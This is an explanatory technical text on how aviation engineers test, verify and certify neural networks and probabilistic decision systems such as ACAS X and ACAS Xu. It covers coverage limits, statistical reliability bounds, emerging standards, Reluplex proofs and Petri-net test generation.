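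If the offset in h₁ is changed from −1 to 0, the network computes "A or B or C", and the horn sounds on every normal landing and throughout the cruise, when the gear is up. Both tests still pass and the coverage is still 100%. The −1 has the same function as the word "and" in the hand-written program. The coverage measure took account of that word because it was part of a line of code, but a coverage tool treats the −1 as data.

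In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report that a single test can give a network 100% coverage, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree. This is also true of larger networks, since the same loop can process three weights or three million.

The four tests written for the hand-coded horn would expose the bad offset. Those tests were possible only because the requirement could be written as a formula, and nobody can write one for a network that finds a runway in a photograph.

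### Training data as the specification

Engineers can write a requirement for the runway detector as a whole, such as locating the corners of the runway to within a stated error, but they cannot divide it into smaller requirements for individual weights. Durand and colleagues give several reasons. A network may have millions of weights, and different groups of them matter for different pictures. Training sets their values, whereas the constants of an ordinary flight controller come from physics or from a requirement. The network's intermediate calculations seldom correspond to anything an engineer would recognise.

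An engineer would have to go back to the training examples to explain why a weight has its value. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) therefore treats those examples as an incomplete specification of the component, since nobody can collect a picture for every possible combination of inputs. Designers must assume that the network behaves smoothly between its examples. For instance, they must assume that a network that finds a runway correctly from two miles and from three will also find it from two and a half.

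That assumption sometimes fails. In a well-known demonstration, researchers changed a picture of a school bus too slightly for people to notice, and an image classifier labelled the bus an ostrich. A system can also learn the wrong rule from its examples, like the software that sorted military equipment by the brightness of the picture.

One precaution is a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in the training data. It is difficult to test because when engineers collect a new kind of input, they usually want to train the network on it, and then it is no longer new. They can hold some examples back for testing, but must then assume that these resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will receive in service. The committee found that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

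### Why more testing cannot fill the gap

If the chain breaks, testers could instead treat the component as a black box and run it until they have demonstrated an acceptable failure rate. This is impractical for the most critical functions, because regulators expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. As a rule of thumb, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than three centuries on a thousand test rigs running day and night.

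Butler and Finelli made this argument about ordinary software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined two ways around it. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate at which developers find bugs, but these still need far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that if one version fails, another can still give the right result.

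Using two separately written versions of a program makes a system safe enough only if the versions rarely fail together. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one in every thousand failures of one version coincides with a failure of the other, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times the allowed rate of once in a billion hours. Showing that joint failures are rarer than that takes about as much testing as the teams had hoped to avoid. Two networks trained on the same pictures are even less likely to fail independently.

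DO-178C relies on evidence about the development process instead of a software failure rate, which nobody could measure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard's explanation that the available prediction methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". A learned component weakens the process evidence, and its failure rate is still as hard to measure.

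The National Academies committee contrasts an error rate of 5%, which is excellent on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can achieve. The comparison is loose because a wrong label on one picture is not a system failure. A runway detector that misses the runway in one frame may find it in the next, a fraction of a second later. If misses were independent and each had a 5% probability, the probability of seven in a row would be less than one in a billion. But engineers can't multiply the probabilities this way, because glare that hides the runway in one frame will usually hide it in the next.

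Mathematical proof could replace some of the testing. Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks, including a network built for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. The committee judges current verification methods to be orders of magnitude short of handling the networks that now interpret images.

### A camera that finds the runway

Durand and colleagues, who worked on autonomous cargo aircraft at the company Xwing, tried to build a complete certification argument for one learned function. Their system uses a camera to help guide an aircraft to the runway. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in each image, and conventional software follows the corners from frame to frame and calculates the aircraft's position. As a form of run-time assurance, other software checks whether the corners form a plausible shape and whether the position agrees with satellite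 navigation.

Because of these safeguards, the hazard analysis put the network at level C, with a permitted failure probability of one in 10,000 approaches. This is far easier to demonstrate than one failure in a billion hours. About 30,000 independent approaches without a failure would demonstrate it with 95% confidence. Xwing's cargo airline was making more than 400 flights a week, so it could in principle have recorded that many approaches in about a year and a half, if nobody changed the network in the meantime.

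The team had much less data than that. It trained the network on 23,442 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones, and used another 4,067 to choose the best version. A separate set of 3,488 real images, from nine flights, was reserved for certification. Under the proposed rules, an independent team holds this set and returns only the results, so developers cannot tune the network to the test. Thousands of images from nine flights contain much less information than the same number from separate flights. If the nine flights counted as nine independent trials without a failure, they would show only that the failure probability is below about 28%.

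To get further, Durand and colleagues used an algorithm called Bayesian safety validation. It works as follows:

1. Engineers describe the operating domain by a few measurable quantities and estimate how often each combination will occur.
2. The algorithm picks a combination, and a simulator produces the matching image. The network either finds the runway or fails.
3. The algorithm fits a cheap statistical model to the results, which predicts success or failure in the combinations it has not tried.
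4. It uses that model to choose further tests, concentrating on the boundary between success and failure.
5. It estimates the overall failure probability by weighting the predicted failures by how often their conditions should occur.

If p(x) is the probability of conditions x, and f(x) is the predicted probability that the network fails in them, the estimate is

P = Σ p(x) f(x), summed over all conditions x.

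In a simple demonstration, Durand and colleagues varied only the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. After 33 rounds, the estimated failure probability was 0.0058, which is 58 times the permitted limit. They had stopped the search early to show what a developer could do next. One option was to use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it could meet the limit. Another was to tell developers in general terms where the network failed, without giving them the test images, and have them improve it.

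The method needs few tests, but its result depends on p(x). The demonstration assumes that distances follow a bell curve centred on the runway and cut off at four miles, which puts about 18% of cases beyond two miles. An aircraft that flies the last four miles at a steady speed spends half its time beyond two miles. If all the failures were spread evenly beyond two miles, assuming a steady speed instead of the bell curve would raise the estimate from 0.0058 to about 0.016 for the same detector.

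The estimate also leaves out any condition that nobody listed, such as a newly repainted runway or dirt on the lens. Durand and colleagues reduce this risk by training the network on every runway where the aircraft is due to operate, at 65 airports, along with alternates for diversions. This "healthy" overfitting, as they call it, sensibly makes operating conditions resemble the data, but the evidence applies only to those runways, and only while they look much as they did in the pictures.

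### The aviation standards in late 2026

SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE have been working on a common standard for machine learning since 2019. Their committees, G-34 and WG-114, began by reviewing the existing standards. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explains why those standards do not suit machine learning and what a new one would need. The new standard will be ARP6983 in the SAE series and ED-324 in EUROCAE's.

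ARP6983 / ED-324 is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides for an FAA meeting, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date, after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026.

The draft keeps DO-178C for the code that runs the network and adds a separate process for the learned component. Developers must write requirements for the component and its data, then document how they collected, labelled and divided the data. They train the model and verify it against its requirements. Finally, they must show that it performs as well on the aircraft's hardware as it did on the training computers, since the two may round numbers differently. Engineers call this a W-shaped process because it adds a second V to the traditional V of design followed by testing.

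The first edition covers only models trained on labelled examples and fixed before release. Developers cannot use it for anything above level C, and it does not cover information security or human factors. EUROCAE plans a report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, for June 2027.

EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that makes decisions under human oversight (Level 2) and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). In November 2025 the agency responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and both supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit this general framework to the rules for each branch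 of aviation (Bailey, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, 2025). In June 2026 it also released a draft guidance paper that adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments on it until August.

In its guidance, EASA asks developers for a measurable limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on its test data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives an example of such a limit. With n independent test images, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than √(ln 20 / 2n) at most 5% of the time. For 3,488 images that margin is about two percentage points, which is 200 times the runway detector's target of one in 10,000. The calculation makes the favorable assumption that every image is independent, and it also assumes that the images in service come from the same distribution as the test images. *Formulating an Engineering Framework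 for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all.

The FAA has worked from individual applications. Its 2024 roadmap, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, keeps the existing process wherever possible, starts with low-criticality functions, and separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after release, from "learning" AI, which does not. The FAA objects that the new standard covers mainly how developers build a model and includes too little about the finished product. It wants measurements of the model itself, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

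The standards committees, EASA and the FAA all want to start with fixed models in less critical functions, with controlled data and a stated operating domain. They have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and EASA initially planned to accept no learned components at those levels. Aviation has authorities that can approve a system and thresholds for how often it may fail, but for its most critical functions it still lacks accepted evidence that a learned component meets those thresholds.

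### Extending the old process or building a new discipline

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, believe the existing process can accommodate machine learning if developers supply enough extra evidence. Their main example is a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow algorithm with a small neural network and gave the FAA a description of its design, training data, operating conditions and test results. The FAA approved this as a way to show compliance and did not relax its requirements for the network.

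The case shows that a learned component can pass certification, but it doesn't test the broken step, because the altitude function is level D, where DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing to individual lines of code. The pilot can also ignore a bad recommendation. The original algorithm can serve as a test oracle because it calculates what the network is supposed to approximate, whereas a runway detector has no such algorithm to be checked against.

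The National Academies committee wants a larger change, and concludes that combining machine learning with safety engineering requires a new engineering discipline. It found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and rarely work together. Machine-learning researchers usually look for models that work in as many settings as possible and judge them by their average error, whereas safety engineers start with a defined operating domain and the harm that each failure could cause.

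Its proposed method first divides the operating domain into scenarios. Engineers set an accuracy target for each one, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm, and collect enough data to meet them. This prevents training from improving average accuracy at the expense of rare situations. A separate verification team writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, that is some evidence that the requirements are right.

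The committee also wants components to report their uncertainty so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously. Those reports must be calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 0.15 happen 15% of the time. The scenario method can set a separate target for each place, but engineers still have to calibrate the component for an assumed mix of situations in service. In the earlier example, a pedestrian detector that reports 0.15 after an alarm is calibrated for the original road, but at the school gate a pedestrian is present after about 67% of alarms.

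## Airborne collision avoidance: proofs about a decision table and a neural network

In September 2018 RTCA accepted the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which the FAA developed to keep aircraft from hitting each other. ACAS X reasons with probabilities. It tracks nearby aircraft, estimates where they might go next, and tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. It is the strongest counterexample to the view that engineers do not know how to test probabilistic reasoning. Its developers ran tens of millions of simulated encounters, and researchers working with them proved theorems about its advice.

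ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, which large airliners must carry. TCAS follows hand-written rules, as Katz, Moss and colleagues explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025). TCAS predicts whether two aircraft will pass too close if both keep flying straight and, if so, picks the weakest instruction that restores enough vertical separation. Simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do. But needless alerts became more common as traffic grew, and the rules interact so closely that developers struggled to predict the effect of even a small change.

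### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X uses a table of numbers instead of rules. The developers calculate the table by modelling an encounter as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. In the airliner version, ACAS Xa, a state consists of the difference in height between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the previous advisory, and the time until they are dangerously close horizontally. The actions are the possible advisories, including none. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random and the pilot takes a random time to respond. The developers assign a very large penalty to a collision and much smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

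A method called dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment the aircraft pass. If c(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in state s, and p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′, the expected cost of the action is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summed over all next states s′,

where V(s′) is the expected cost of the best action in s′. The table stores Q for every combination of state and action.

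A toy version has two states and two actions. The other aircraft is either at the same height or safely above or below. The software chooses twice, ten seconds apart, between giving no advisory and advising a climb. The penalty is 1,000 units for being at the same height when the aircraft pass, and 30 for each climb advisory. If the aircraft are at the same height, the chance that they still are ten seconds later is 0.3 with no advisory and 0.1 with a climb advisory. If they are separated, the chance that they end up at the same height is 0.01, whatever the software does.

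| Decision | Heights | No advisory | Climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Same | 300 | 130 |
| Last | Separated | 10 | 40 |
| First | Same | 46 | 52 |
| First | Separated | 11.2 | 41.2 |

At the last decision, with the aircraft at the same height, a climb costs 30 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 130, and no advisory costs 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. The first decision uses the best costs from the last one, which are 130 at the same height and 10 otherwise. No advisory then costs 0.3 × 130 + 0.7 × 10 = 46, and a climb costs 30 + 0.1 × 130 + 0.9 × 10 = 52. Waiting is better because the problem will probably go away, and there is still time to climb if it doesn't. The real policy also delays the alert when two aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, until it is clearer which one will end up higher.

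In flight, the exact state is uncertain. The tracking software supplies a belief, which is a set of possible states with a probability for each, and ACAS X uses those probabilities to average the costs in the table. If the chance that the aircraft are at the same height is b, then at the last decision issuing no advisory has an expected cost of 300b + 10(1 − b), and advising a climb has an expected cost of 130b + 40(1 − b). The climb has the lower expected cost when b is above 0.15. At b = 0.2, the software therefore advises a climb, even though there is an 80% chance that the aircraft are already separated.

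This averaging assumes that the sensors will have revealed the true state by the next decision. If they reveal nothing new in those ten seconds, the true cost of waiting at the first decision is 67 units, not 46. Waiting is still better than climbing immediately, which has a cost of 69, but the assumption can change the choice in other problems. Checking the table's arithmetic would not expose such an error, so testers also have to run the complete system.

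### Millions of simulated encounters

To build a world model for testing, researchers took nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States, picked out the encounters, and fitted a statistical model of how encounters begin and how the aircraft move from one moment to the next. A simulator can draw any number of new encounters from this model. Testers then count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

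Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, reproduce results that the FAA presented to RTCA:

| Set of encounters | Number simulated | Near-collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near-collisions per 10,000, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

On another set, ACAS Xa also issued about half as many alerts as TCAS.

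If every encounter in the largest set counts equally, TCAS had about 33,000 near-collisions and ACAS Xa about 27,000, so chance explains almost none of the difference. But the improvement ranges from 17% to 54% depending on which encounters the testers simulated. The benefit in service therefore depends on the mix of encounters there, which more simulation from the same model cannot determine.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

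Random simulation is also a slow way to find out how a system fails. To help validate ACAS X, Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. The simulation uses random numbers to determine how each pilot flies, and a learning algorithm chooses the seeds for those numbers and receives a score for the result. A near-collision earns a large bonus, while a miss loses points in proportion to the distance between the aircraft. The score also includes the logarithm of the probability of what happened at each step.

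Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely route to a near-collision gets the best score. Three manoeuvres with a probability of 0.1 each score −6.9 in total, whereas a single manoeuvre with a probability of 0.0001 scores −9.2. The search therefore ranks three fairly unusual events above one extremely unusual event.

Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting positions with two aircraft and found near-collisions in 18, then found them in 25 out of 100 with three aircraft. Because the algorithm was trying to cause failures, these counts are not failure rates. The searches are useful because they show how failures happen. In one encounter, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulator allowed for the pilot to react, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. In a three-aircraft encounter, each pair exchanged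 messages to decide which aircraft should climb, and the pairs' messages contradicted one another. All three aircraft then received the same instruction and gained no separation. The developers already knew of this rare flaw and were working on it.

The team also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, looking for encounters where only one failed. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near-collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerts later, which avoids needless alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Whether that is a fault depends on the relative weight given to needless alerts, which the developers had to choose.

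The simulated pilots always obeyed the system's advisories after a fixed delay, and the simulated sensors had no noise. When a search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

### Flight tests and the standard

The developers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major developmental tests. They used them to correct and validate the simulator, collect pilots' opinions and find faults. Katz and colleagues, several of whom helped develop ACAS X, explain that such flights are not meant to demonstrate that a system meets its safety requirements. Even 279 encounters without a failure would have shown only that the failure probability was below about 1%, far too weak a bound for this system. A nine-month operational evaluation across the United States then led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

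RTCA and EUROCAE develop standards for these systems by consensus among regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and controllers. The design team regularly showed the committees its safety and alerting results, and other groups often ran their own evaluations. The standard for ACAS Xa is DO-385A, and an FAA order, TSO-C219, gives manufacturers instructions for building compliant equipment. The standard includes the decision logic as computer code, so manufacturers do not design their own. They still have to show that their software implements it correctly, usually by following DO-178C.

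ACAS Xa thus had accepted evidence and an authority to approve it. The threshold was also easier to agree on, because the committees could ask whether ACAS Xa was safer than TCAS, the system already in service. A driverless car or an autonomous weapon usually has no certified predecessor to be compared with.

### Proving that an advisory keeps aircraft apart

Simulations estimate how often an advisory fails, but they cannot rule out failure. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) set aside the probabilities used to calculate the table and asked whether the aircraft's motion would keep them apart if the pilot followed a given advisory. They modelled the encounter as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions.

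For example, two aircraft are flying level, head-on and at the same height, and one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The pilot flies level for five seconds and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft reaches its target speed, its gain in height t seconds after the pilot responds is

25t − 25² / (2 × 8), or about 25t − 39 feet.

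The aircraft gains the necessary 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. The advisory therefore works if the two aircraft have at least 10.6 seconds before they come within 500 feet horizontally. Jeannin and colleagues worked out general conditions of this kind and used a theorem prover, software that checks every step of a proof, to show that these conditions guarantee safety. The proof covers every response the model permits, including pilots who climb harder than the advisory requires.

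They then checked the ACAS X table against these conditions at all 648,591,384,375 of its grid points. Assuming a three-second delay, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advisory was provably safe or no advisory could guarantee safety. At the remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed the conditions but another would have met them.

A second comparison, which assumed that the pilot responds at once, produced counterexamples at 2.4% of the points. In one, the equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and the other aircraft is 1,200 feet above it, descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would pass through the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally. But the table's advisory is not to climb. The equipped aircraft levels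 off in the other's path, and about 20 seconds later they pass with 67 feet of vertical separation. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then began to improve.

Most of the 15 billion counterexamples were less serious. The 2015 analysis assumed that the pilot follows the first advisory forever, whereas the real system can correct that advisory a few seconds later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal et al., 2016) accounted for these corrections. Under one set of assumptions about the pilot, this cut the number of counterexamples from 15 billion to 278 million, or about 0.04% of the table. At another 12 billion points, no advisory met the conditions. Checking all the points under 16 sets of assumptions took about eight days on a 480-core cluster.

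Jeannin and colleagues call this comparison a thorough test of the table, but not a verification, because they checked only the grid points and ACAS X interpolates between them. For example, if the costs of climbing, descending and levelling off are 0, 10 and 4 at one point and 10, 0 and 4 at its neighbour, the costs halfway between them are 5, 5 and 4. The software therefore selects levelling off, which is not the best action at either point.

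The proofs also assume that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known perfectly and that the intruder (the other aircraft) flies in a straight line. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer criticised earlier analyses for restricting the intruder so severely, and modelled the encounter as a game between the two aircraft.

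Proof was possible only because the test oracle was unusually simple. The equations of motion show whether two aircraft come within the stated distances, but no comparable equation determines whether a shape beside the road is a pedestrian.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

A second version of the system, ACAS Xu, is for unmanned aircraft and can also advise turns. RTCA published a standard for it, DO-386, in 2020. During development, its table of turning advisories took up more than two gigabytes, which worried engineers because certified aircraft computers have little memory. As an experiment, they trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

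Each network is small, with 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs are the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested an earlier version of ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can give a wrong answer for an input between any two tested ones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an algorithm that can check every input in a given range.

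The algorithm relies on the fact that each unit, like those in the landing-gear example, is either active and passes on its weighted sum unchanged, or inactive and passes on zero. Once the active units are known, the whole network is a set of linear equations, and standard methods can decide whether any input breaks the required property.

Here is a network with one input x, between 0 and 4, and two units:

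h₁ = max(0, x − 1), h₂ = max(0, 3 − x), and output y = h₁ + h₂.

To prove that y never falls below 1.5, the algorithm looks for an input that makes it do so:

| h₁ | h₂ | Possible inputs | Output | Below 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 1 to 3 | 2 | No |
| Active | Inactive | 3 to 4 | x − 1, at least 2 | No |
| Inactive | Active | 0 to 1 | 3 − x, at least 2 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | None | – | No |

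The four cases cover every input, so the property holds. If y must instead never exceed 2.5, the third case gives a counterexample, because the output at x = 0.2 is 2.8. Tests at x = 1, 2 and 3 would have missed it.

With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits, so no computer could try them all. Reluplex avoids most of the splitting. It starts with a trial solution in which some units' inputs and outputs do not match, repairs these one at a time, and splits a unit into its two cases only after repeated repairs fail. It also tracks the range of values each unit can take. If x in the example lies between 1.5 and 2.5, both units must be active and there is nothing to split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often settled all the others. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

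### What Reluplex proved

The Reluplex team checked ten properties:

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 8 |
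| Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear" | 42 | Proved | 3 |
| Nearby intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 |
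| Very distant intruder: "clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

The hours are totals for the checks that finished. The two properties were violated for different reasons. After "weak left", one network gave advice that disagreed with the original table. Signs of this fault had already appeared in simulations, and the engineers planned to retrain the network. The other 35 violations occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, which the team decided was acceptable. In those cases the requirement was wrong. A proof tool cannot detect that, so someone who understands collision avoidance had to judge the counterexamples.

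Each proof covers only a limited set of situations. "Straight ahead and approaching" means an intruder between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about three and a half degrees of dead ahead, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. The team monitored the rounding errors but acknowledged that this did not fully guarantee sound answers.

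None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Each concerns a single advisory, whereas a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how both aircraft respond. The Reluplex team suggested closing this gap by combining its method with the hybrid-systems proofs.

### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

The ACAS Xu networks helped to start a research field that now has an annual competition. Teams submit tools that read networks and properties in standard formats, and the organisers run them all on the same kind of hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes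 the latest round, held in Lisbon, which compared the tools' speed and the size of the problems they could handle. Testers of autonomous systems rarely have such a direct way to compare methods.

Leading tools now calculate ranges for all the units first and split only where they must, which lets them handle networks far larger than those of ACAS Xu. They can check some image classifiers, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, the type engineers commonly use for images. The usual property for an image classifier is that small changes to a given picture will not change its label. Proving this for a picture of a school bus would rule out small changes that make the network label it an ostrich, but it wouldn't show that the network will recognise a bus in a different picture.

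Some researchers therefore measure how often a camera system is wrong and include its errors in the proof. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this for a closed loop, in which the camera's estimate determines the action and the action determines what the camera sees next. They use recorded runs to build a Markov decision process with a range for each probability instead of a single value. A program then finds the highest chance of failure those ranges allow.

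As a simplified example, suppose a camera misjudges its position in 12 of 400 independent frames. The true error rate is probably between 1.6% and 5.2%, and the proof must hold for all rates in that range. Before using the system somewhere new, testers collect fresh data there. If they see 9 errors in 100 frames, the chance that the true rate is still in the range is below 5%, so the proof gives almost no assurance about the new place. Peper and colleagues' method reports this chance alongside the safety guarantee. They tested it on an artificial route-following task and on a standard computer problem in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, both much simpler than flying an aircraft or driving on a road.

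### When the surroundings change

ACAS X depends less on such estimates because most of the aircraft it meets carry transponders, which report an aircraft's identity and altitude by radio. Gliders and ultralights may not carry them, so detecting these aircraft takes radar or cameras, whose errors are harder to model. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a statement by a working group of the engineering society IEEE, says it is unclear how to verify that a system's internal world model matches its surroundings.

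The testers' model can also be wrong, or become wrong. TCAS reflected the air traffic and aircraft performance of the 1990s. Its needless alerts increased because the traffic changed, even where the software worked as designed. For new kinds of aircraft, there may be too little data to build an encounter model, in which case developers have to rely on expert judgement. In January 2025 a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington, D.C. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as a reason to introduce ACAS Xr, a version that extends collision avoidance to helicopters.

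Regulators and researchers can detect some of these changes by collecting the reports that TCAS and ACAS X broadcast by radio whenever they issue an instruction to manoeuvre. Years of TCAS reports showed where the TCAS rules conflicted with normal traffic patterns, and the ACAS X developers used those reports to remove many of the needless alerts.

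## Generating tests from a Petri-net model of the surroundings

The simulated encounters for ACAS X came from nine months of radar tracks, but nobody has comparable records of how a damaged building shifts around a rescue robot. Testers can instead write down what each object near the machine can do and have software work out the combinations. Andrews, Abdelgawad and Gario proposed this for driverless cars in *Towards World Model-based Test Generation in Autonomous Systems* (2015). A year later they applied it to rescue robots, using Petri nets to describe the surroundings. Their test world model leaves out the machine and contains only the independent actors it will meet.

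### How a Petri net works

A Petri net is a diagram of a process in which several things can happen at once. Circles, called places, stand for conditions such as "pedestrian on the pavement", and a token in a place means the condition holds. Bars, called transitions, stand for events. Arrows connect places to transitions and transitions to places.

A transition is enabled, meaning that its event can happen, when every place with an arrow into it holds enough tokens. When it fires, it removes tokens from those places and adds tokens to the places its outgoing arrows lead to. Let M(p) be the number of tokens in place p. Let W(p, t) and W(t, p) be the numbers of tokens that transition t takes from p and adds to it. Then t is enabled if M(p) ≥ W(p, t) for every place, and firing it gives

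M′(p) = M(p) − W(p, t) + W(t, p).

A marking is the full list of token counts, and it describes the state of the whole net. A marking is reachable if some sequence of firings leads to it from the initial marking.

Suppose a car under test is approaching a pedestrian on the pavement and a parked van. The pedestrian has three places (pavement, crossing, across) and one token, which moves along them. The van also has three places (parked, pulling out, gone) and one token. The four transitions are "step off", "reach the far side", "pull out" and "drive away". Together the two actors have nine markings:

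| | Van parked | Van pulling out | Van gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on pavement | M1 (start) | M2 | M3 |
| Pedestrian crossing | M4 | M5 | M6 |
| Pedestrian across | M7 | M8 | M9 |

In M1, both "step off" and "pull out" are enabled. Firing "step off" leads to M4, and firing "pull out" after that leads to M5. Each path from M1 to M9 is a possible test:

| Test | Order of events | Markings visited |
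|---|---|---|
| A | Step off, reach the far side, pull out, drive away | M1, M4, M7, M8, M9 |
| B | Pull out, drive away, step off, reach the far side | M1, M2, M3, M6, M9 |
| C | Step off, pull out, reach the far side, drive away | M1, M4, M5, M8, M9 |

Test A fires all four transitions, so it achieves 100% transition coverage of the net by itself. But in that test, the pedestrian has safely crossed before the van moves. Only test C presents the car with both hazards at once, in marking M5. Covering every marking takes all three tests.

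A net can also show how actors constrain each other. Suppose the van's driver and the pedestrian both wait for a clear road. The tester adds a place called "road free" with one token. "Step off" and "pull out" each take this token, and "reach the far side" and "drive away" return it. M5 is now unreachable, and tests A and B cover the other eight markings. Leaving M5 untested assumes that everybody looks before moving, but a driver who doesn't look can still bring about that marking.

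A model of n independent actors with three states each has 3ⁿ joint markings, which is 9 for two actors and 59,049 for ten. If ten actors each move forward through their states as in the example, 8,953 of the markings are exactly ten firings from the start. Each test passes through only one of these, so visiting every marking takes at least 8,953 tests. The number of possible firing orders grows even faster, from six for two actors to about 2.4 quadrillion for ten.

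### From a list of actors to a list of tests

To limit this growth, Andrews and colleagues keep a separate small model of each actor and combine paths through the models, instead of building one joint model. Their first example is an entrance ramp on a US highway. The method has four steps:

1. **Structural model.** The tester draws a diagram of the types of actor, their attributes and the messages they can send. The ramp has a traffic light, lane markings, a speed-limit sign, a passenger car and an emergency vehicle. Andrews and colleagues left out pedestrians for simplicity.
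2. **Behavioural model.** The tester describes how each actor changes state. The 2015 version uses communicating state machines, which send each other messages when they change. The light alternates between red and green every 30 seconds, for example, and vehicles react to it. The 2016 version uses Petri nets.
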